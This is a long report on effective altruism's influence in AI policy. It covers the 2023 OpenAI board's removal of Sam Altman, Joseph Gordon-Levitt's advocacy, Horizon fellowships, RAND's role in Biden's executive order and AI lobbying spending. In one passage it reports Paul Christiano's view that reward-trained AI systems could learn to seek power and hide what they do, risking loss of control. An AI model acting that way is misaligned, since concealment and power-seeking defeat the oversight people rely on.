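Gordon-Levitt said "we" when he described what the panel was there to promote, which in his view was thinking rationally. He was clearly a sympathiser, but he didn't call himself an effective altruist on stage.

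### McCauley's route to the board

McCauley's ties to the movement are much stronger. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a law review article on AI start-ups, describes her as a former chief executive of GeoSim, an Israeli company that models cities. She also sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group on AI policy. According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), she was by then a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND and a board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several of the movement's other main organisations. Earlier in 2023, MacAskill had named her among a small group of "senior figures" in effective altruism.

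McCauley's role at Effective Ventures makes her a public adherent of effective altruism, whether or not she uses the label. Because the role carries responsibility, it is much stronger evidence of her commitment than attending a conference in 2016.

McCauley joined OpenAI's board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, was already a director. OpenAI's tax filings list her but don't show who proposed her. Effective altruist connections may well have helped, but she also had a background in technology companies, and OpenAI was appointing several outsiders that year.

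Helen Toner joined the OpenAI board in September 2021. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and by then worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. Karnofsky left the board that autumn because his wife was helping to start Anthropic.

At the end of 2022 OpenAI had nine directors. Three left within the next seven months. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, resigned over possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Elon Musk, left in the same month, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president. None of these departures had any obvious connection to effective altruism, but they reduced the number of votes Altman's opponents needed for a majority from five to four, and four directors voted against him.

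### Five days in November 2023

| Director | Role | Reported links to effective altruism | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | None | Returned as chief executive; regained his seat in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president and board chair | None | Returned as president without a seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | No post; sympathetic views on AI | Lost his seat |
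| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Disputed | Kept his seat |
| Helen Toner | Think tank researcher | Former job at Open Philanthropy | Lost her seat |
| Tasha McCauley | RAND scientist | Board of Effective Ventures | Lost her seat |

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman. Brockman wasn't at the meeting. OpenAI announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had therefore lost confidence in him. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but wanted him to stay as president. He quit the same day. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman later said she was the only member of the management team who had known in advance. Microsoft, OpenAI's most important partner, found out about a minute before the public did.

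By Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees, the directors reportedly wanted Altman back. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming service Twitch. Fortune (2026) reports that at some point during the ouster, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

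Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement to bring Altman back. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board who stayed.

### The case for blaming effective altruism

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture investor in OpenAI, immediately blamed effective altruism. In Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. Semafor noted that Khosla had dismissed concerns about unusual company structures with "who freaking cares?" less than a week before he and other investors were left with shares of uncertain value.

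Semafor reported that three of the six directors had deep ties to effective altruism, and that Sutskever's views on AI were broadly sympathetic to it. The donor Jaan Tallinn told the site that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". His criticism is more awkward for the movement than Khosla's because he shared its fears about AI. But he was talking about corporate governance, and he didn't explain why these directors had voted as they did.

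In September 2023, two months before the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists" and that their dealings with the movement mostly concerned AI safety. The first claim was hard to defend in McCauley's case, because she was on the board of Effective Ventures.

The third name on Semafor's list was D'Angelo. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. He had also repeatedly voiced worries about AI like those of effective altruists. Fan and Nguyen call Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley adherents but leave D'Angelo out. They are more interested in Poe, a chatbot service he was developing, which they see as a competitor to OpenAI. They seem right to leave him out, since sitting on the board of a donor's software company is a business relationship and many people worry about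 AI.

Fan and Nguyen also suggest that ideology may have influenced Toner and McCauley's decisions, and that Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic gave the two women a possible conflict of interest. Wrecking OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would have been one way to help Anthropic, but the suggestion that they had this motive is an inference from affiliations. The article is also unreliable about individuals in places. For example, Fan and Nguyen write that Sutskever left OpenAI for Anthropic, when he founded his own company.

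The simplest problem with the ideological explanation is that Toner and McCauley had only two of the board's six votes. With D'Angelo they had three, still not a majority, so they could not act without Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who held no post in the effective altruism movement.

### What the directors and executives testified

The directors said little in public at the time, which helped other people's explanations spread. Much more became public in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission.

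Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for *The Verge*, report that she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not to any single act. She had given a similar account on a podcast in 2024. She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

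Jurors watched parts of McCauley's recorded deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the board was worried about lies, complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, and Altman's resistance to oversight. She described repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and said other people copied his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Two people with every reason to defend their own decision may not be the best witnesses to it. Sutskever and Murati are more useful, because neither held a post in effective altruism. Sutskever testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026),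 Murati complains of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had signed the letter demanding his return, so she evidently thought OpenAI needed him anyway, or at least that it wouldn't survive if he didn't return.

Altman denied the charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to California Insider, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, but the jury never had to decide whether to believe it. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and didn't rule on the merits.

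An earlier review supports the directors' account of their motive. After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. It found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The new board was formed as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so it had some reason to prefer a finding that nobody had been worried about safety. Even so, its lawyers gave essentially the same reason for the firing as the directors who had lost their seats.

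Candour and safety are hard to separate completely. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board could really oversee the business, just as the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who expects AI to become extremely dangerous has more reason to insist on accurate information from the chief executive, and may lose patience sooner. Effective altruism could have affected the decision in this way without being its cause. But a director with no such beliefs could also fire a chief executive for misleading the board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board shouldn't tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. (Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Musk's version of the facts was true.)

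Most plausibly, Altman's colleagues brought complaints about his honesty to a board that had become unusually small, and two of the directors who heard them were there partly because of their work on AI safety. If either of the two had refused to remove Altman, he would have stayed. It is impossible to know whether other independent directors would have voted differently on the same complaints, but D'Angelo, whose links to effective altruism were weak at best, also voted to remove him.

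### What the firing changed

The vote to remove Altman badly set back those who wanted a cautious OpenAI. He returned within five days, and the two directors with the clearest links to effective altruism left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI dissolved her team that year. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the episode weakened oversight of safety by showing that investors and employees could overrule the board. If Toner and McCauley had voted no, Altman would still have been running the company, but they would probably have kept their seats.

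The directors handled some of this poorly. Semafor cited an early report that they had apparently not consulted lawyers or communications staff first. They gave employees and investors one vague sentence about candour, and most of the evidence supporting it became public only two and a half years later.

In May 2024, McCauley and Toner argued in *The Economist* that AI companies can't govern themselves, because self-governance does not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit, and that governments should start building effective rules. They wrote that they had once been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure. They also warned about regulatory capture, which complicates the idea that the movement wants rules to protect its favourite companies.

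In September 2026 OpenAI gave a seat on its nonprofit board to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Christiano (2026) explains his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI could soon take over AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next, and that this might produce superintelligence within months. Companies also train their systems to earn as much reward as possible, which could teach those systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, though he calls these numbers a rough statement of his beliefs. He doesn't think any part of the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to make the risk acceptable.

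Christiano expects that most people might die if OpenAI's project goes wrong, which gives him a strong motive to intervene, but whether he has the power is less clear. He serves on the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk but, like the old board, depends on the company for accurate information. He hopes that OpenAI will slow development where necessary, and asks others to judge it by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If the committee delays or blocks a release, outsiders will have evidence of that kind. His appointment at least suggests that the events of 2023 didn't permanently exclude AI safety researchers from OpenAI's board.

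### Gordon-Levitt's campaign

Gordon-Levitt had interests in technology long before he campaigned on AI. Best known for *3rd Rock from the Sun*, *500 Days of Summer* and *Inception*, he founded HitRecord, an online community where artists collaborate, which had more than half a million members by the time of the EA Global panel. His United Nations biography mentions several opinion articles arguing that AI companies should pay people whose work they use for training. He supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, and after the governor vetoed it in 2024, he and the actor Mark Ruffalo wrote a *TIME* article calling the veto a mistake, according to RadicalxChange's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt*.

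Gordon-Levitt campaigned much more often in 2025. At a United Nations forum that June, he argued that "your digital self should belong to you", and in September he made a video for *The New York Times* about the dangers of Meta's chatbots to children (Deseret News, 2025). In a talk published in his newsletter, he said he opposes leaving generative AI to companies that care only about profit, but doesn't oppose the technology itself.

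Gordon-Levitt made his case at length in December 2025, at a Fortune conference for people in the AI business. "Are you in favor of erotic content for 8-year-olds?" he asked, referring to reports about chatbot companions on major platforms. He said corporate ethicists had approved such features, so companies' internal policies were obviously not enough. He compared the algorithms in AI toys to slot machines and warned of "synthetic intimacy", in which a chatbot replaces the human contact that children's brains need in order to develop.

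He argued for regulation on the grounds that a company that puts the public good first can lose to a rival that doesn't, so only the law can protect companies that want to behave well. He also accused AI companies of building their products on stolen work, and said that a system in which they take all the profit and the people who made the training data get nothing couldn't last.

Stephen Messer of the technology company Collective[i], who was in the audience, told Gordon-Levitt that his arguments were falling apart in a "room full of AI people". Messer said that privacy rules had destroyed the American facial recognition industry and that China had taken the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt had dismissed talk of a race with China as "storytelling", but he agreed that the US shouldn't give up ground and needed a middle way. He replied that opponents of regulation tend to pick out bad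 laws to argue against all of them, which is fair but doesn't answer Messer's example.

In January 2026 Gordon-Levitt went to the Utah legislature to support a bill that would make technology companies produce child-safety plans. "I'm a dad," he told the committee, according to Daily Dot's *This is what we want*. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, partly agrees with him. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt shares fears about AI at Utah conference* quotes Cox saying that government should stay out of how companies develop AI but step in when they offer children sexualised chatbots. A month after his visit to the legislature, Gordon-Levitt appeared at the US Capitol to support repealing Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

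The United Nations made Joseph Gordon-Levitt its first Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance in March. The job is voluntary and gives him no power to make rules. He works with the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy, to help the public follow debates that are usually dull. In July he recorded a message for a UN meeting on AI in Geneva, calling for policies that are "effective, enforceable and fair", in the words of UN Web TV's *Message by Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Global Advocate for Human-centric Digital Governance* (2026).

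Gordon-Levitt's language has grown harsher even as his positions have become more official. In August, TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Joseph Gordon-Levitt*, 2026). At the dinner for the list in September, he said that AI companies were operating in a way that "the law should be shutting them down" (Dodds, *'The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down'*, 2026).

### How close he is to effective altruism now

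The usual effective altruist argument about AI starts from the risk of extinction. Gordon-Levitt mostly talks about the harm AI companies are already doing to children who form attachments to chatbots and to artists who aren't paid for their work. He is also angrier with the companies than many effective altruists are. In October 2026, on his way to speak at the United Nations, he said that people should be "concerned about the people building AI" rather than scared of an AI, according to *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Sounds the Alarm on AI Models* (Ray, 2026). Some effective altruists work for the people building AI, and others hope to get grants from them.

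Much of this is closer to the populist and AI ethics camps. In the same interview, also covered in The A.V. Club's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt, in his new U.N.-appointed role, addresses AI impact* (2026), Gordon-Levitt listed the decline of democracy and of human empathy among his worries. He also said that AI companies are betting on taking over the whole economy, which he said would be totalitarianism. Some people in AI safety share this fear of concentrated power, but a trade unionist with no interest in AI safety could share it too.

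Yet when the interviewer asked why anyone should listen to an actor, Gordon-Levitt told people to read *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on keeping AI under human control. He also recommended Yoshua Bengio and posts by people who work on "alignment and safety and policy", and offered himself as a shortcut for anyone who didn't want to read all that. This is an AI safety reading list. TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* reports that he has also signed a public statement against building superintelligence for now. So he seems to take the movement's central worry seriously, though he usually campaigns on something else.

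Gordon-Levitt has good reasons to care about both subjects, since he has three children and AI companies trained their models on the work of people in his profession. A suspicious reader could instead trace his focus on children to his own advice at EA Global, where he said that rational argument wouldn't work on a large audience and that the movement should tell emotional stories. But many parents and actors who have never heard of effective altruism make the same complaints.

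Gordon-Levitt appears to have made no recent public statement claiming or rejecting the effective altruist label. His United Nations biography doesn't mention the movement. He also has a profile at RadicalxChange, a nonprofit outside the movement that promotes new designs for democracy and markets. Its ideas are closer than effective altruism's to his campaign for people to own their data. It is fair to say that he admired effective altruism in 2017, but his present relationship to it is unknown.

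After the video about Meta's chatbots, Meta spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that Gordon-Levitt's wife used to be on the board of OpenAI, Meta's rival. This was an odd reason to suspect him of bias, because McCauley had left the board almost two years earlier, after trying to remove OpenAI's chief executive. Gordon-Levitt's complaints about stolen work and missing laws also apply to OpenAI as much as to Meta.

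McCauley and Gordon-Levitt's marriage does not show that either directs the other's views. Both think companies competing for profit can't be trusted to regulate themselves, and they have presumably discussed it. But she could have come to that view on OpenAI's board, and he could have come to it by watching social media companies. By his account, a friend introduced them both to effective altruism at the same conference.

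Attending a conference is also weak evidence of belief. In June 2026 Gordon-Levitt responded to reports that he had taken part in Dialog, a private gathering run by Peter Thiel, by saying "There were a wide variety of people" (Lindsay, 2026, *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Addresses Ties to Peter Thiel's Secret Society*). Taking part would not show that he shares Thiel's politics. His remarks at EA Global are better evidence of his views than his attendance there, because he praised the movement's ideas and explained why, but he made them nine years ago.

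## Fellows, think tanks and advisers in government

A fellow in a senator's office may be the only person there who knows much about AI. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone directly to work only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire someone (Irwin 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office*). In most offices, a single aide handles AI along with other subjects, with the help of briefings from committee staff. Since 2022, donors connected to effective altruism have paid for specialists to fill this gap.

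### How a Horizon fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. It began as a project of Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 class of fellows, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022). Remco Zwetsloot ran the project and then turned it into a separate nonprofit. He is a political scientist who came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Helen Toner's think tank at Georgetown. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he says Open Philanthropy was always going to be one funder among several.

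Outsiders can't easily check how far Horizon has moved beyond its first funder. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The largest 2024 grants in the tax records collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, so the records don't identify the original donors. Horizon's policy is to refuse money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

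Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They generally need to know a technology well, but they don't need policy experience. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time and mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos for it. In April and May they approach offices and think tanks, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Most receive several offers.

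Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Its classes of fellows could still lean towards effective altruism if effective altruists are more likely to apply, which is plausible because the movement's careers charity encourages people to work in AI policy.

Horizon pays the fellow's salary once the placement starts. The base rate is $130,000 a year for fellows, who typically have three years' experience or a doctorate. It is $78,000 a year for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. Zwetsloot said then that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later turn down a government salary. Junior fellows serve six months and can go only to think tanks. The others serve a year and may be able to stay for a second.

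In federal agencies, such arrangements rely on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend their employees to the government while continuing to pay them. Agencies don't have to report these loans to the government's central personnel office, which Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained about in a 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation. Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, but finding out how many AI staff across the government are on loan, and who pays them, would require asking each agency.

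The host organisation directs and supervises the fellow's work. Zwetsloot's early examples include projects that have little to do with human extinction, such as auditing AI tools for equity, studying technology infrastructure in Africa and helping to run the health department's free COVID test programme.

Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government roles. A similar programme, TechCongress, has placed 130 technologists in Congress, and 35 of them have become permanent congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The two rates aren't comparable, because Horizon's includes policy jobs outside Congress. But both programmes aim to start careers, which makes them a bargain for donors, who pay for a year or two of work and may influence who advises the government for decades.

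### What Politico and Semafor found in 2023

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three main partners were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Each of the three had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). So did Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

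Lazzaro is a little unfair to call this covert influence, because Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship publicly. Still, few people who dealt with Heinrich's office would have thought to look up who paid his adviser.

These senators were at the centre of the Senate's work on AI, but they may have taken on fellows because they already cared about the subject. Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the first class of fellows. The inquiry's results also don't look much like an effective altruist programme. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap whose most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development.

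In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published a week after *Politico*'s article, Matsakis (2023) described several new policy groups and traced most of them to effective altruism. The ties vary a good deal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. Eric Gastfriend, the co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had also co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, but said he was paying for the new organisation entirely himself.

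Daniel Colson, who launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023, had once co-directed a project to start effective altruist groups at every college, but by then he was distancing himself from the movement. Anonymous donors in technology and finance funded the institute, which met with two dozen lawmakers in about its first two months. Around the same time, the Center for AI Safety, which unlike the institute had Open Philanthropy funding, registered its first federal lobbyist.

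### From a grant to a policy

The best-documented case of influence on a policy involves RAND. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for work on AI risks. On 30 October that year, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Politico* reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, particularly for section 4, which required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models.

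In a September letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz added that the order included all six policy recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee the month before Biden signed it. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. But the Washington Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week.

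Some of Cruz's letter is unreliable. He calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. The evidence about the drafts is good, though, and it is reasonable to conclude that RAND helped write the order.

It is much less clear that the order would have been very different without Open Philanthropy's grants. The White House had already persuaded seven leading AI companies to make voluntary promises about safety testing in July 2023, so it would probably have wanted some reporting rule anyway. RAND has advised the government since the 1940s, and officials might well have consulted it without the grants, though RAND would have had fewer people working on AI. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

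Critics also trace export controls on AI chips to this network. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites government records showing that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 law. CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls.

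The same records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so taxpayers paid for his time in the White House. This counts against the obvious inference that Moskovitz bought a policy that suited his investment. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Many people in Washington who had never heard of effective altruism also wanted to keep advanced chips from China's military. The grants may have mattered earlier, by giving Buchanan and Matheny a place to develop their expertise, but Cruz made a stronger claim when he wrote that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

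Public evidence usually doesn't show how much a fellow influences a congressional office. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version. During the fellowship, Banks's office also wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren's about Nvidia's relationship with China. His office didn't reply when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The fellow may have influenced Banks, or Banks may have already been worried about China and wanted an expert, and the timing is equally consistent with both.

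Other organisations claim credit more openly. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* praises two of its fellows for their work on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 nuclear energy law. If nuclear engineers serving as fellows can help with a law, AI specialists presumably can too. It would be surprising if Horizon's fellows had changed nothing, although nobody has publicly tied a particular clause of a federal law to one of them.

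### The British summit

Matsakis notes that *Politico* had also tracked the influence of groups linked to effective altruism in Britain, where Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The summit, at Bletchley Park, focused on the most powerful models, and Sunak used it to launch an AI Safety Institute to test them. Effective altruists had wanted government testing of this kind. But Sunak had heard about the danger from AI companies as well as from effective altruists. In May 2023 he discussed the risks with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street.

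British policy has outlasted Biden's order. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election but renamed it the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the government made Jade Leung the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Leung had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group that Tasha McCauley advised, and then at OpenAI. She had also been the institute's chief technology officer, a job that was enough to qualify her as an adviser.

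The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* announced that Senator Cruz had asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations had failed to register as foreign agents. It singled out the centre for lobbying American officials about AI. The request is not evidence that anyone broke the law.

### Horizon under Trump

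Trump's return could easily have ended these programmes. His administration revoked Biden's order and turned the US AI Safety Institute, where Paul Christiano had been head of AI safety, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". In April 2026 the White House ousted the centre's new head, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Hostility towards the company is not evidence about Burns's own philosophy.

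By September the hostility extended to effective altruism itself. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

Yet the Horizon Institute for Public Service has kept growing. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing a class of 35, its largest so far, according to one of its job advertisements. It has also started a Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon lists the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, among the employers of its former fellows.

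Horizon's willingness to work with both parties has probably helped it place fellows. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Horizon says it takes no policy positions. An organisation that openly campaigned for AI regulation would find it much harder to place people in this administration. Agencies also still need people who understand AI, whatever their leaders think of effective altruism.

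### Whose worries officials hear

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funders. The usual defence, that Horizon's donors don't instruct the fellows, seems to be true but only partly answers the objection. By paying for experts on AI and biotechnology rather than, say, wages, Open Philanthropy helped decide which subjects congressional offices would know most about. An aide could also hear a similar warning from a fellow, a think tank and an academic centre without realising that one foundation had funded all of them.

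The fellows don't all agree with their funders. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that they hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation.

Defenders also point out that privately funded fellowships are an old practice in Washington. Scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress for decades, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped to fund staff in Biden's science office. So Horizon isn't unusual, but the practice may still be unhealthy, and Schmidt's funding drew the same complaint. A sensible reform would require every organisation that lends staff to the government, whether it is funded by Moskovitz, Schmidt or the nuclear industry, to name its original donors, including those who give through donor-advised funds.

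Another criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies already do to people. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has argued this for years. In March 2023 she and three colleagues responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in AI training. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. Gebru's earlier research had measured one existing harm, finding that commercial face analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

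Critics of the fellowships similarly told *Politico* they feared that Congress would spend its time on long-term risks and neglect rules that would restrict companies now. If the critics are right, the companies benefit, because a rule about future superintelligence would have little effect on them until they are close to building it.

The record since 2023 gives little support to the fear that worries about extinction crowd out other AI issues, though the fear is reasonable because lawmakers' time is limited. RAND supplied drafts for section 4 of Biden's order, but the order still had separate sections on workers and on civil rights. Schmidt's money supported an office that was working on algorithmic discrimination, and one of Horizon's fellows worked on auditing AI for equity. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images, including AI-generated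 ones, posted without the subject's consent. Congress has passed no comparable law about extinction, although one would expect more legislation on it if it had crowded out everything else.

Gebru's objection may be stronger outside Congress. A young researcher who wants to work on AI policy will find well-paid fellowships and think tanks that a funder concerned about catastrophe helped create. The same researcher might well have studied discrimination if the jobs had been there. Testing this would require comparing how much funders spend on each kind of work and where their grantees end up.

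### Fellowships and lobbying budgets

Defenders of the fellowships argue that industry has far more influence, and it certainly lobbies on a much larger scale. Lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI that year.

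The company figures in the table come from Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns for political reform, and from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The safety group in the table is the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress about catastrophic risk. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reports that the center spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second.

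| Organisation | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | $16.62 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million |
| Center for AI Policy | about $152,000 (January to June only) |

At that rate the Center for AI Policy would have spent about $300,000 over the full year, a tenth of OpenAI's total and less than a fiftieth of Alphabet's. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet also lobbies on many other subjects and there are other safety groups. Anthropic is hard to classify because it lobbies for its own interests, but also on export controls and AI safety standards, where it often agrees with the safety groups. It spent over $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

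Lobbying budgets also leave out fellowships, one of the main ways money linked to effective altruism reaches Washington. Good Ventures granted Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The grant may cover several years, and much of it pays for work unrelated to what Moskovitz wants. But comparing only the lobbying figures makes the safety camp look much poorer than it is.

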